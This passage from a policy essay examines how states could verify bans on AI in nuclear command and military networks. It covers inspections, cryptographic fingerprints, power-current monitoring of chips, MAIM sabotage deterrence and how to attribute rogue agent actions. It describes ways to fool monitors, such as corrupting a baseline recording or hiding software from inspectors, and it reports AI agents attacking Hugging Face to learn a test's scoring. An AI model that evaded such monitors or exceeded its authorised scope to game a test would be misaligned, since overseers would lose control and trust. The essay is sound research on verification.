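or about 42%. The fraction is the chance that all five are among the 90 sites that nobody visits. To raise the 42% to 95%, inspectors would have to visit 45 sites. They could also return each year with a new random sample. If the same five sites went on breaking the rule, the chance of visiting one of them would reach about 93% after five years.

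This calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that early nuclear inspections concentrated on the sites states had declared and missed others. The calculation also assumes that the violation is still there when the inspectors arrive and that they can recognise it.

Unlike a missile in a silo, which meets both of those conditions, a program may meet neither. Staff can remove forbidden software in minutes and reinstall it once the inspectors have gone. If they remove it before nine out of ten inspections, the chance that ten inspections uncover a violation falls from 42% to about 5%. Surprise inspections would help, but a state could also keep the software elsewhere and install it over a network in a crisis.

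Inspectors also have no fixed object to count. Deleting a program in front of them, unlike destroying a missile, may leave the state with any number of copies.

### What the proposed methods could prove

A state could demonstrate its procedures to a rival by letting observers watch a drill in which a false warning arrives and no launch message goes out until two officers act. The observers would learn that the crew can carry out the procedure, but not whether it would do so in a war. The drill could also reveal how long each step takes, which could help anyone planning to strike first. Such demonstrations are still only an idea for AI in nuclear command.

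Inspectors could also question the people who operate the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, three of which rely on people: interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Nuclear forces screen their staff for loyalty, and an officer who told a foreign inspector about a secret system would probably be committing a serious crime.

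To check hardware and links, an inspector could trace the cables from the launch equipment, confirm that none leads to a computer running AI, and leave seals that visibly break if someone opens a cabinet. This would prove a good deal about how the equipment is connected, but it would also show the inspector the network's layout. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. It also cites a judgement that the strictest audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

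Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and nuclear inspectors could tell the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can similarly show what a trained AI model will do. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of such models in terms people can understand, but their methods are not yet good enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive.

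A cryptographic commitment would make it harder to change software in secret. A state gives its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of its launch software. A secret random number is mixed in so that the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the code. On a later visit, an inspector calculates the fingerprint of the software on site and compares it with the one the state provided earlier.

If the fingerprints match, the file has not changed since the state made its commitment. But the inspector hasn't read the file, so it could have contained an AI model from the start, and the machine may be running a different file. Each repair would also require a new fingerprint, so a rival could see how often the system was repaired. Programmers use such fingerprints every day, but using them to check launch software is only a proposal. More advanced techniques, called zero-knowledge proofs, let someone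 prove a statement about a file without revealing the file, but somebody would first have to turn "contains no AI" into a precise mathematical statement.

Protected computing hardware could help show whether the machine is running the file. Some chips run only software with an approved signature, and some can issue a signed report of what they have loaded. Baker and colleagues note that versions of these features are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. The unsolved problem is trust in the supplier, who might have built in a hidden weakness. A nuclear-armed state is unlikely to install its rival's chips in its launch network, and the rival would have little reason to believe a report from chips it had no part in making.

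A separate device on the cables would avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for such a device in AI data centres. It would record the traffic in a way that both sides could trust and check later. In a nuclear network, the device would record the messages that a state most wants to keep secret.

Monitoring computing power has progressed furthest in the laboratory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers it one of the most promising areas for verification because advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power supply of one AI chip. They could tell from the current alone, with about 97% accuracy, whether the chip was training a model,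 running one or doing other work. The chip's own readings would be easier to collect, but its operator could fake them.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar sensor to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. The method caught nearly all the hidden training, including training Kimpson had disguised. However, it compares the current with an earlier recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

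Both experiments used a single chip and required physical access to it. The larger schemes that Baker and colleagues describe concern thousands of chips working for months, so they would be most useful against a secret project to train a powerful model. They would be almost useless for checking whether a model influences the launch decision, because a model that advises a leader could run on one server.

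The most practical approach may be to reduce how much inspectors have to check. Two states could require that every launch depend on a mechanical switch that only a person can turn, with no electronic way around it. Inspectors would then examine the switch and its wiring instead of millions of lines of code. This would provide good evidence that a machine could not launch by itself, but no evidence about whether the person turning the switch had been misled.

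### Why useful inspections can be dangerous

Some researchers are optimistic about verification. Baker concludes that with enough preparation, checking rules on AI development could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, though he is writing about projects that use thousands of specialised chips. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states to expose their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is also cautiously optimistic, but it would be surprised if the tools that industry is developing protected secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

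In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why those secrets matter so much. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. An agreement requires monitoring that is good enough for the first state to expect to be caught if it cheats, but not so revealing that the second state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

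More access makes it easier to catch cheating but also to plan an attack. If deterring cheating requires more access than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq in the 1990s, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Because the inspections were never thorough enough to reassure other countries, Iraq could not prove that it had no banned weapons, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

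The conflict is worst when the weapon is small, resembles civilian equipment and is kept close to other secrets. States were able to limit large warships between the world wars because spies could count them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit because they are harder to observe without inspections. AI software in nuclear command has all three traits, and almost everything around it is secret.

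An inspector trying to confirm that no AI system can release a launch order would want to know where the command posts are, which links carry orders, and which backups take over when a link fails. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation would want the same information. A state that had revealed it might fear a disarming strike and give its commanders permission in advance to launch, in which case the inspection would have made unauthorised use more likely.

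It helps that some rules need less checking than others. In a simplified version of the model, a state cheats if what it expects to gain by getting away with it exceeds what it expects to lose by being caught. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, it pays only when

gain ÷ loss > *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

At the 42% from the sampling example, the gain would have to exceed about 71% of the loss, but at 5% it would have to exceed only a little more than 5% of the loss. Secretly building extra missiles might easily bring that much gain, but secretly letting a machine launch them rarely would. Light inspections, such as checking the mechanical switches, might therefore be enough for a ban on AI launch authority, though not for a ban on AI in warning or planning.

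Using an AI inspector may also limit how much an inspection reveals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest as a speculative idea that an AI system could examine code on site and report only whether it complies. The system could stay on site afterwards, so human inspectors would not leave with knowledge of the code. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, which raises the supplier problem again.

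Daley (2026) is less hopeful in *Proving the Negative* that technology will solve this, because the same AI tools that detect violations can extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A state therefore has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data in ten years. If it shares less, more doubt remains about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the state more worried about spying.

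No technical test can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The United States and China could similarly begin with the parts of an AI agreement that are easiest to check. Baker favours an incomplete system that gives inspectors enough authority to close the gaps later, if governments are willing.

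### What should follow a violation

Researchers have written much more about detecting violations than about responding to them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves responses to future work, and Scher and Thiergart (2025) set enforcement aside in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on responses that escalate with its severity, such as closer inspections followed by loss of market access. He also warns that if a forbidden model is discovered only after someone has finished and copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

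The response to a rogue AI action should differ from the response to deliberate cheating. If a government faces sanctions whenever it admits that an agent has escaped its control, it will stop reporting such incidents. A state that reports an incident promptly and stops the agent could owe only an explanation and repairs, while one that hides the incident would face penalties.

### The argument that the rule enforces itself

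A more optimistic view is that rules against unauthorised use need almost no enforcement. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attack that nobody ordered would endanger the state that owned the weapon, because the victim might retaliate.
2. That state gains nothing from such an attack, since it could have ordered the same attack if it had wanted one.
3. Its leaders can tell whether their controls work, and can improve them if they don't.
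4. They will therefore keep their weapons under control whatever their rivals do, and nobody needs to inspect or punish them.

The history of coded locks partly supports this. The United States adopted them without a treaty, but slowly, because control competed with other aims.

Speed is one of those aims. A state gains nothing from an unauthorised attack, but it may gain a lot from the loose controls that make one more likely. A leader with ten minutes to respond may worry more about failing to retaliate than about a malfunction. Commanders who defend networks face the same trade-off every day, because an agent that waits for approval may respond too slowly to stop an attacker.

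Rivalry makes leaders accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists feared could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

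A state also suffers only part of the harm from its mistakes. Suppose that releasing a barely tested agent before a rival does is worth 5 units to a country. The agent has a 10% chance of causing an incident that would do 20 units of harm to the country and 80 to the rest of the world. The country's expected harm is 2 units, so releasing the agent looks worthwhile to it. The expected harm to everyone, including the country, is 10 units, which is twice the gain.

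Misplaced confidence undermines the third premise. OpenAI had every reason to keep its agents away from Hugging Face and did not know that they were attacking it. Military leaders can also sincerely want to stay in control without realising that they have lost it. Outside inspectors or testers would be useful even to a state that did not intend to cheat, because they might find faults that its own staff had missed.

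The argument is therefore convincing for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, where a single failure could destroy the state responsible. It is much weaker for cyber agents, because most of their failures will do limited damage, largely to other people, and a government can survive many of them without changing its behaviour.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that treaties without the threat of force will fail. They propose that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has five steps:

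1. A state that builds AI far better than people at nearly everything would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the system or lost it.
2. Rivals can discover such a project through espionage.
3. They can disable it fairly easily, and its owner cannot fully protect it.
4. They would rather disable it than accept the danger.
5. A state that is tempted to try knows all this, and so holds back.

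They claim that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To support the third step, they argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual. The responses they describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes, which they consider probably unnecessary. They would also place data centres far from cities and use inspections to spare ordinary AI services.

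An advantage of the proposal is that it does not depend on states trusting each other. But the second step looks unreliable. Daley notes that a developer could spread training across several companies or countries, or find methods that need fewer chips. The first step also leaves a dangerous amount to judgement, since a rival has to decide when a project has stopped being ordinary research and become a bid for dominance.

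A deeper problem is that covert sabotage is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, because training runs often fail on their own, which gives an attacker cover. But they also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads what is happening. If a state puts a sabotaged run down to bad luck, the attack has not deterred it. It may also wrongly blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate.

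Sabotage could cause the failure it is supposed to prevent. One form they describe is tampering with a model's weights or training data so that it performs poorly. If the owner did not notice the damage and put the model into military service, the model might be more likely to exceed its authorised scope.

MAIM concerns large projects to build future systems. An agent that repairs military networks would not look like a bid for dominance, and a model inside a rival's nuclear command would be too dangerous to sabotage because the rival might think a war had started. The threat of sabotage may discourage a reckless race, but it offers little protection against rogue or unauthorised use of the military AI that states already have.

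### Telling a rogue action from a denied attack

If an AI agent disrupts a country's missile-warning network, the victim first has to find out whose agent it was. Identifying the model may not help much, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and an intruder can steal access to a closed one. Investigators would look at the servers the agent used, the credentials it held and where it sent its data. But a third country could have planted any of this evidence to start a war between two others.

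The victim then has to judge whether anyone ordered the attack. It could look at what else the suspected state is doing. A government that meant to disable a warning network before a nuclear strike would probably be preparing its forces too, and would hit several parts of the network at once. An agent acting outside its scope might instead do things that make sense only for its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how a test was scored, which no criminal or spy would have cared about. But investigators learned this from OpenAI's own records, which a rival government would not normally have.

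States could prepare for this with the same fingerprints that inspectors might use for software. Every hour, each side would calculate a fingerprint of its military agents' orders and actions and give it to the other. After an incident, the owner could reveal its records for the relevant hours, and the victim could check them against the fingerprints to see that nobody had rewritten them. Because the fingerprints would be sent on a fixed schedule, they would not reveal how busy the agents were. The records would not rule out an order that a general had given in person, but they would make a false story harder to invent.

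Each piece of evidence can be weighed by how much more likely it would be after an accident than after a deliberate attack. Suppose that in a tense crisis the victim thinks there is a 20% chance that the incident was an accident, which is odds of 1 to 4. The absence of military preparations is three times as likely after an accident, and a matching record with no order in it is eight times as likely. Multiplying these gives

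(1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 8 = 6

or odds of 6 to 1, which is a chance of about 86%. The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A careful attacker might have hidden its preparations and kept the order out of the record as part of the same plan, in which case the second piece would add much less.

An incident could also fall between accident and attack if a government released a poorly controlled agent near a rival's networks, hoping it would do something useful. The government could truthfully say that nobody ordered the result, and its records would contain no order to expose what it had done. States could discourage this by agreeing that an agent's owner must stop it and repair the damage, whatever anyone intended. The victim would then need to prove only whose agent it was, though intent would still matter in deciding whether to use force in return.

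Even a good investigation may take weeks, but a leader who fears a missile attack has only minutes. In those minutes, the victim can disconnect the affected network, switch to other sensors and ask the suspected owner for an explanation, through an incident channel if one is working. These steps are all fairly easy to reverse if the attack turns out to have been an accident.
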